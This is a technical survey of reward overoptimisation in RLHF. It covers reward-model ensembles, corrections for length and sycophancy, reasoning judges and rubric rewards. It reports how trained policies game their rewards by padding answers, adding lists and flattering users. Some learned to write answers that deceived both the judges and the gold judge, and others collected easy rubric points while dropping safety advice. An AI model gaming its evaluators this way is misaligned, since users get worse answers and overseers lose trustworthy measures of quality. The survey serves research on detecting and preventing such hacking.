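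Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second judge, Google's PaLM 2 language model, which was not trained on the human comparisons. Its ratings showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's did. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can make the same errors, which makes a remedy look better than it is.

The policies' answers showed five patterns that no ensemble prevented. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data but roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. The individual members rewarded the same patterns, so averaging them changed little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for close decisions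 but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to one that satisfies that bias.

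### What correlated members are worth

How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how far its members' errors coincide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each member's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose that each error averages zero and has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean of J errors is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

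(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

For five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is σ²(0.2 + 0.48) = 0.68σ², compared with 0.2σ² if the errors were independent. The ensemble does as well as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent reward models, which here is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

Adding members barely helps at this correlation, since even an infinite number would leave a variance of 0.6σ². Reducing the correlation to 0.3 would lower the variance with five members to 0.44σ². The formula fits the earlier experiments, in which Coste and colleagues found little difference between four and five members, and Eisenstein and colleagues gained more from members with separate pretraining.

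The formula itself is an old one from survey sampling. Afrin and Shihab's contribution is to work out what the remaining error does under optimisation. In best-of-n, the answer with the highest score is likely to be one with a large positive error. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's mean error. If the errors are normally distributed, the limit on the best of several draws that Aouad and colleagues used applies here too, and the largest of n errors is on average at most

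√(2v log n)

With 32 draws, a single reward model can overrate the chosen answer by up to 2.63σ on average. The limit is 2.17σ for the five correlated members and would be 1.18σ if they were independent. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt would add to the overrating but would not change which answer is chosen. The expected loss of quality compared with the best answer drawn is at most twice the limit, and actual losses may be much smaller.

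### What disagreement cannot reveal

The penalised mean relies on disagreement as a warning sign. Once the members' zero points are lined up, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected variance among their scores for one answer is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Suppose five reward models each have error variance σ², and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the ensemble mean, is 0.32σ². Averaging removes this part of the error and leaves the other 0.68σ² in the mean. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² while the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.92σ². An ensemble can therefore look more certain when its average is less accurate, because its members' errors have become more similar.

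An ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose all five members give an answer a 3. The answer may really be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and every member may overrate it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so no way of combining them, such as taking their mean, minimum or variance, can distinguish the two. In general, adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires either assumptions about its form or a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

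If the anchor underrates an answer by one point, every member appears to overrate it by one point, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error the members share. Two anchors can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. A developer measures the members' errors against each anchor separately and computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels the anchors' noise on average. In a simulation, this method came within 0.002 of the true error variance of 0.625, while a single anchor overstated it by roughly the variance of the anchor's noise.

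Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensembles. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an anchor is most needed.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab built ensembles from five open reward models in three model families and used a reward model from a fourth family as the anchor, the reference for answer quality. Two small language models wrote the answers, and the ensembles picked the one they scored highest out of 32. Measured against the anchor, ensembles of four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles overrated the chosen answer by 33% less for one language model and 46% less for the other, but the loss of quality relative to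 the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. Noise in the anchor would make the members look more alike than they are, so 1.5 may be too low. The comparison with a single model also varied which reward models were used, as well as how many.

A cleaner test used school mathematics problems, where a program could check each final answer. Afrin and Shihab tried every subset of the five reward models to separate the effect of ensemble size from the choice of members. On 120 test problems, the mean of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the reward models did individually, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

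Selecting answers by the full ensemble's mean reward gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Selecting by the worst case or the penalised mean gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. No rule reliably selected more correct answers than the plain mean. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

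Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper bound on the remaining error in an ensemble using two anchors. On the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to make the bound useful, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed. None of their tests used new human judgements.

### Cheaper substitutes

Running several reward models on every answer multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Sharing most of the network between the models reduces it. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three scoring layers performed about as well as three full reward models when scored by a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters.

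*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single network, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model. Averaging works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but would normally produce a useless network if the models were unrelated. The need for a shared pretrained model rules out separate pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

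In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity inside one model by copying some of its layers eight times. One copy is always active, and a small routing network selects which of the other seven to use for each piece of text. They train the model on human comparisons, then merge the copies into ordinary layers using weights fitted on 1,000 comparisons. PPO with the versions that had used four or six of the seven optional copies at a time generally reached higher gold rewards than PPO with four-member ensembles or a version of WARM with three reward models. The gold reward still declined after its peak, but it stayed well above that reached with an ordinary reward model.

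The judge in that comparison was a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same human preference data as the reward models it evaluated. In the work of Eisenstein and colleagues, this arrangement made remedies look too good. The baseline was also weak. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, and the best merged model reached 57.6%.

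Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. Their training method samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, so a scoring error does most harm when it flips the sign. For each answer, Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's scoring layer would have to change to flip it:

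Δ = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's internal features from the group's average

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of change they want to guard against. With an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 5, Δ is 0.1, and an ε of 0.05 halves the answer's influence. Answers with Δ below ε get a negative weight, as if their advantage had the wrong sign. The calculation adds almost nothing to training time.

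On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, against 21% with standard training. Gains were smaller for larger policies, and one 1.5-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the smaller policies, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones. These judges had also labelled the training comparisons. Ono and colleagues used them to choose every method's settings, which a developer without access to the true preference could not do. The method still needed a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

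The same experiments also tested a three-member ensemble with the penalised mean. It did worse than standard training in all four summarisation settings, scoring 6% against standard training's 21% for the smallest policy, but better in both settings with general instructions. Each member was smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but using larger members did not fix the poor result for the smallest policy. The consistent gains that Coste and colleagues reported for the penalised mean may therefore depend on the task.

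Ono and colleagues' method also works poorly when the reward model is confidently wrong. If the reward model overrates an answer by a wide margin, the advantage is large, and Δ is large too unless the answer's features are very unusual. When both are large, the error keeps nearly all its influence on the policy.

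## Removing the preference for long answers

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make, such as a preference for long answers. Developers who know about such a mistake in advance can target it directly. Length is the best-studied case. Longer answers tend to be better because detail takes more words, but a policy can also add words without adding anything useful.

### How length earns reward

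A slight preference for longer answers in the data can become a strong one in the policy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied, among other data, human comparisons of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model given only which answer was longer would fit these comparisons best by scoring the longer one log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, higher. The policy that maximises this reward minus a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the longer answer by e^(0.23/β). With β at 0.04, the weight used in the paper, the odds rise by a factor of about 300.

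Reward models take the whole text as input, but the one Singhal and colleagues studied relied on length far more than the data justified. They tracked how confidently it ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. When it was confident, it usually ranked the longer answer higher, whether or not that was the answer people preferred. Length was easy to learn from a small set of clear examples, but the subtler qualities behind the other choices were harder to learn.

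They then trained policies with 7 billion parameters against these reward models. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens (word-pieces) wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | Generated conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
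| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found within length bins (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Wins over the starting policy, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Wins over the starting policy, reward for length only (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The StackExchange policy had less room to lengthen its answers because they were already close to the length limit.

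The last row of the table comes from policies trained without any learned reward. Singhal and colleagues rewarded these policies only for approaching a target length, and the policies did about as well as those trained on human or simulated preferences. The language models that judged the comparisons may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description.

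These results are for small models from 2023, and the WebGPT reward model ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly. NVIDIA's largest reward model later kept answer length steadier.

Singhal and colleagues found that the obvious fixes worked poorly. When they used a stronger KL penalty, penalized length directly, or left long answers out of training, the answers still ended up longer than the starting policy's, and some runs failed to raise the reward at all. They also balanced the comparisons by dropping pairs until shorter answers won as often as longer ones at each difference in length. On StackExchange, this produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and beat the standard one 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's ranking accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Having less data may explain some of that drop, but the result suggests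 that the reward model had learned little apart from length.

A developer who judges reward models by ranking accuracy therefore has a reason to keep the bias. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models length as an explicit input instead of removing its influence, and added measures of toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. With these inputs, the models' scores for telling preferred from rejected answers rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a model predicts raters' choices better, but it will also reward padding where raters favour it.

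### A second score that absorbs length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two scoring layers, one for quality and one for length. During training, the model predicts raters' choices from the sum of the two scores, so the length score can account for choices that length explains. Training minimises the usual ranking loss plus

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length + |w_Q · w_L|

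where w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two layers. The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, the second pushes the length score's correlation towards one, and the third makes the layers use different features. Chen and colleagues also fix the size of the weights, because a quality layer with all its weights at zero would otherwise satisfy the first and third terms. Once training ends, they discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

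With a 7-billion-parameter model and about 22,000 comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Ranking accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although the preferred answer was longer in 66% of test pairs.

The quality score was still biased towards longer answers, however. When raters preferred the shorter answer, the quality score matched their choice in only 45.4% of cases, up from 39.3% for the standard reward model. The reported accuracies together imply that the quality score favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model and 66% for the raters. One likely reason is that training computes the correlation with length across answers to many prompts. That correlation can be zero even if the model usually gives a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

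The policies still improved. GPT-4, the main judge, tends to favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average answer lengths. When answers averaged 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best trained with a standard reward model, even after the researchers extensively tuned the standard method with length penalties and limits on extreme rewards. Eight students also compared answers from policies matched for length and preferred ODIN's in every matchup.

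### An information bottleneck

ODIN needs a developer to name the unwanted feature. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, instead limit how much information about an answer can reach the scoring layer. Their reward model summarises each answer in a short list of numbers, 128 in the best setting. For each number, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the number at random from that normal distribution. A small network turns the list into a reward. The training loss adds β times the KL divergence between these distributions and a standard normal one, which for each number is

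½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If a number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every answer, it carries no information and adds no penalty. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss when β is 0.1. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of raters' choices by more than the penalty it adds.

Length does help to predict those choices, so this objective doesn't guarantee that length is removed. But policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model on a dozen sets of prompts. In a gold-reward experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, gold reward eventually fell with a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model but kept rising with InfoRM. Miao and colleagues also trained on real human comparisons and used GPT-4 to judge the policies. Against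 a standard reward model with a KL penalty, InfoRM won 49% and lost 19.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and won 68.6% and lost 9.8% on summaries. Any preference GPT-4 has for long answers would have lowered InfoRM's win rates.

The advantage did not hold in every test when Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. On prompts that test harmlessness, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against one trained with the standard reward model and a KL penalty. The researchers then penalized answers whose lists of numbers lay far from those of the starting policy's answers, because the answers GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were usually such outliers. With this penalty, the same policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. Although the bottleneck improved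 the reward model, the policy still needed to be restrained.

### Editing a finished reward model

Both methods require training a new reward model. The method in *HARVE* edits an existing one, using pairs of a good answer and an answer written to exploit the reward model. The score is w · h, where h is the model's internal description of the answer and w is the scoring layer's weights. For each type of exploit, the method takes the pairs that fooled the reward model, averages the difference in h between the exploit and the good answer, and scales the result to length 1. With a single such direction v, the new weights are

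w_new = w − α(w · v)v

Suppose w is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), and the model represents a good answer as (2, 1) and an exploit as (2, 3). The good answer scores 10 and the exploit 18. With α = 1, both score 6, because the edit removes the only feature on which they differ. With α = 1.25, the weights become (3, −1), so the good answer scores 5 and the exploit 3.

The chosen α was above 1 for all eight reward models tested, and reached 2.5 for one. Each edited model therefore penalises a feature it used to reward. This corrects the exploits in the test, but it could also penalise good answers that have the feature.

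The exploits covered law, policy and compliance. They were on average only 1% longer than the good answers and tested faults other than length, such as invented authority and missing caveats. On the three or four types of exploit selected for each model, the edit raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while the better of two fine-tuning methods raised it by 7.4 points. On the remaining types, three of the eight models became worse by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The side effects were larger on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models that also helped to determine α. One 3-billion-parameter model improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. None of the tests involved training a policy against an edited reward model.

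*HARVE* also tests how closely the exploits relate to style, using a style direction estimated by comparing the model's internal representations of long and short good answers. This direction overlapped considerably with the exploit directions but correlated at only 0.20 with the actual difference in length between the answers in a pair. Removing style alone lowered accuracy on the selected exploits by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the part of each exploit direction unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points and removing the complete directions raised it by 16.7. In these models, length belonged to a wider group of features that a correction for word count would miss.

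### When correcting for length does not help

DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer can add a length correction to its training objective. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as judge. With or without the correction, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell as its KL divergence from the starting policy grew. At small divergences, the corrected policy did worse than the ordinary one. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

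Part of the corrected policy's disadvantage may come from GPT-4's own preference for long answers, since the policy did better once the win rates were adjusted for length. That preference would not explain why the corrected policy's win rate still fell with further training. The comparison covers only one dataset and one policy size.

A second analysis by Rafailov and colleagues suggests why the correction did so little. They measured how much of the change in each answer's probability could be predicted from its length. Length predicted more of the change in a 1-billion-parameter policy than in larger ones, and more when the policy stayed close to its starting point. Length therefore mattered least for larger, more capable policies that had moved far from their starting point, where overoptimisation is a greater concern.

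They trace the underlying problem to the comparisons, which leave much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. DPO's loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between A and B or gives all of it to C. If the three answers are equally long, correcting for length doesn't help rule out C.

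Removing one bias can also push the policy towards another, depending on how strongly the developer optimises it afterwards. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 2 points for each standard deviation of extra length and 1 point for each standard deviation of extra list formatting. Suppose also that the two features are independent and normally distributed among the starting policy's answers. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, with penalty weight β, shifts each feature by its reward per standard deviation divided by β. With β at 0.5, average length rises by 4 standard deviations and average list formatting by 2, at a KL divergence of (4² + 2²)/2 = 10 nats.

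If the developer removes the reward for length and keeps β at 0.5, the shift towards lists stays at 2 and the KL divergence falls to 2 nats. If they instead train until the KL divergence is 10 nats again, the shift towards lists grows to √20, or about 4.5. A developer who fixes one bias and then trains harder because of the improvement can therefore make an unnoticed bias worse. The continued overoptimisation that Rafailov and colleagues found is consistent with this, but they did not identify which features replaced length.

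### A penalty for sycophancy

Length is unusually easy to correct because a program can count words. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is harder to measure, and it was the fault behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measure it with a linear probe, a single-layer classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity. They trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples, and it classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. The new reward is

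reward − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

In the first set of examples, every sycophantic answer agreed with the user, so a probe trained only on these examples learned to penalise all agreement, even with true statements. Papadatos and Freedman added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

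To test the penalty, researchers asked a language model for comments on 300 poems. In some prompts the user claimed to like the poem, in others to dislike it, and in the rest gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the comments were more positive when the user stated each opinion than when the user gave none. For a model that ignores the user's opinion, the gap between the rates for liking and disliking should be near zero. When a 13-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers, the gap grew with the number of answers, but it shrank when the penalty was added. A 7-billion-parameter reward model already reduced the gap without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

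Targeted correction can therefore work for a feature that only labelled examples can define, at least under light optimisation. Choosing the best of 32 answers moves the policy only about 2.5 nats, and reinforcement learning would be much more likely to find flattering answers that the probe misses. The test was also similar to the probe's training data, which included comments on other poems. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle and left the penalty's effect on overall answer quality to later work.

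## Reward models that write out a judgement before scoring

The corrections for length and sycophancy address faults that developers already know about. A reward model that outputs only a number does little to help them find new ones, because scores of 1.3 and 0.8 don't show which qualities made the difference. A generative reward model, often called a judge, is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict. Developers hope that writing the assessment makes the verdict more accurate, and that they can spot bad reasons by reading it.

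The judge usually receives a prompt with two answers, writes its analysis and ends with "A" or "B", which a simple program extracts. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on labelled comparisons. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not, regardless of the content of the analysis.

A correct verdict is a weak signal of sound reasoning, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares judging with mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that models almost never reach the correct one through invalid reasoning. When models judged pairs of answers, they often reached the correct verdict but wrote a flawed critique.

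A judge can reward a policy by comparing its answer with a fixed reference answer, giving 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or by grading the answer on its own. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use grades from 0 to 9 and average them, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 makes a reward of 7.4. Writing out the judgements takes a lot of compute, and they needed as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

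### Two judges with the same accuracy

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two different judges, the general-purpose language model Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which is more than twice as large and specialised for judging. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three standard sets of comparisons.

Both runs started from Qwen3-8B and used PPO on prompts from a public dataset of human preferences. Another model had written a reference answer to each prompt, and the policy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer exceeded the reference's length by more than a limit that fell from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones. All other settings were identical.

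The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving on tests of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests. Excessively long responses are unlikely to have caused the collapse, since the length limit applied to both runs.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written assessments. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a judge compares a sympathetic answer with a clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but gives that answer's bulleted list as the reason. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and suggest that a policy trained with such a judge learns to produce the superficial feature instead of the quality people wanted.

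Lai and colleagues compared the judge's reasons with reference explanations. One set of comparisons, HelpSteer3, includes reviews written by people, which Google's Gemini-3-Pro merged into one reference explanation per pair. The other sets contain only labels, so they gave Gemini-3-Pro the label and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. Gemini-3-Pro then picked out the decisive factors in each reference and checked whether the judge had named them. Vague reasons, such as one answer being "more detailed", did not count.

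| Set of comparisons | Correct verdicts (%): Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts (%): RRM-32B | Correct verdicts given for wrong reasons (%): Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts given for wrong reasons (%): RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

RRM-32B was right for the right reasons in about 31% of HelpSteer3 comparisons (0.747 × (1 − 0.590)), compared with 44% for Qwen3-14B.

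People repeated the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's assessments, all from HelpSteer3, and Gemini-3-Pro agreed well with them, scoring 0.90 on F1 (which combines false alarms and misses). On the other datasets, the reference explanation is a model's guess at why people chose as they did, and no one tested those guesses against people's actual reasons.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The fix, also called R-Align, gives the judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict matches the label and a second model finds that the judge's reasons match the reference. Lai and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B for this check because Gemini-3-Pro would have cost too much to run throughout training. They trained judges of two sizes and used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

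| Judge | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 (%) | Of these, wrong reasons (%) | Policy's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no judge training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict rewarded | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons rewarded | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, no judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict rewarded | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons rewarded | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

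Rewarding only the verdict made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. A policy trained with this judge did hardly better than one trained with the original judge. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the policy's average score by about two points at both sizes.

Part of that gain may come from training the R-Align judges on explanations written by a much stronger model, while the other trained judges learned only from labels. The policies also still got worse on some tests. With the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9, which was lower than the score with the judge trained on verdicts alone.

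*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project by Alibaba's Qwen team, found the same pattern using human reasons. The team split the HelpSteer3 reviews into single points and counted how many a judge recovered. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of points recovered from 25% to 21%, and raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching the human points, recovery rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, which other annotators had reviewed, recovery rose only from 24% to 25%. The policy trained with the improved judge scored 69% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, against 62% with the judge trained on verdicts alone.

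### What a written assessment shows about the score

A reader can check the claims in a written assessment. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a request for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the human expert, but it praised that answer for its emoji and for stating that it was under the limit, which o3-mini did not check. It gave none of the expert's four reasons. Neither a score alone nor a count of correct verdicts would have shown this.

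But the assessment doesn't show what caused the verdict. A judge may pick a winner from surface features and then write reasons to fit, and the surge in one-sided praise suggests that this happens. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so sound reasons don't guarantee a verdict that follows from them. Testing whether a stated reason affected the verdict would require changing the answer, for example by correcting a factual error the judge cited, and checking whether the verdict changes. Comparing the assessment with a reference explanation can't show this.

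A written assessment can be convincing even when the label it supports is wrong. Lai and colleagues instructed Gemini-3-Pro to support whatever label it received, and to cite tone, brevity or formatting if the answers did not differ in substance. When a label is mistaken, R-Align therefore trains the judge to reproduce both the label and a plausible explanation for it.

Policies can also fool judges that reason. In a gold-reward experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B acted as the gold judge and labelled the training data for smaller judges. Policies trained with judges that only output a score overoptimised at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though overoptimisation began later with larger judges. But gold reward kept rising for policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning.

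The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these successful policies. The policy had learned to write answers that deceived the judge instead of doing what users asked. The same answers deceived the gold judge, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this. They also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard, where this 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a stronger model. High scores from another language model are therefore weak evidence that a judge has trained a good policy. This weakens part of the case for R-Align, because nearly half of its gain over verdict-only training with the larger judge came from Arena-Hard and WildBench, which also use language models as judges.

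Imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered more than simply writing out reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter judges to reason by rewarding them only for matching the gold judge's grades. These judges' agreement with the gold judge was less than one point lower than that of judges that imitated its reasoning, but policies trained with them overoptimised much as policies trained with score-only judges did.

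### Scoring against a checklist

A developer can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the specific prompt, instead of leaving it to decide what matters. The judge marks the answer on each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the criteria might be that the text is in Spanish and that the translation is accurate and complete.

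In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. The model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. It then graded pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy on every item, with help from small programs for items such as required keywords. They then trained the policy with DPO to prefer the better-scoring answer in each pair.

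The comparison runs used the same prompts, policy and training method, but differed in how the preferred answer was chosen. One used Skywork, an ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters. Another used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (strict, all instructions met) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
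| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (corrected for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (corrected for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The judge with a checklist beat the same judge without one on every test, so the gain did not come just from using a large judge. It beat the ordinary reward model on tests whose prompts contain explicit constraints but lost on the two tests of general conversation, so the paper's title is too strong. Grading the answers took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

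### How policies exploit rubrics

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly. Studies from 2026 that train harder, with reinforcement learning, find larger problems.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and science questions and had three frontier models recheck the judge's marks. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge typically erred by passing an answer that met only half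 of a two-part criterion or by crediting a claim that the answer only implied. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

A stronger judge could not fix flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the starting policy's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so adding material raised the score a lot and adding errors lowered it only a little.

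Adding up the criteria makes this worse, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). If a medical rubric has five equal criteria, an answer that meets all of them except telling the user to seek emergency care still scores 0.8. A policy can make up for the missing advice with easy points, such as a reminder to drink water. In the experiments, training a 4-billion-parameter policy on such sums raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help.

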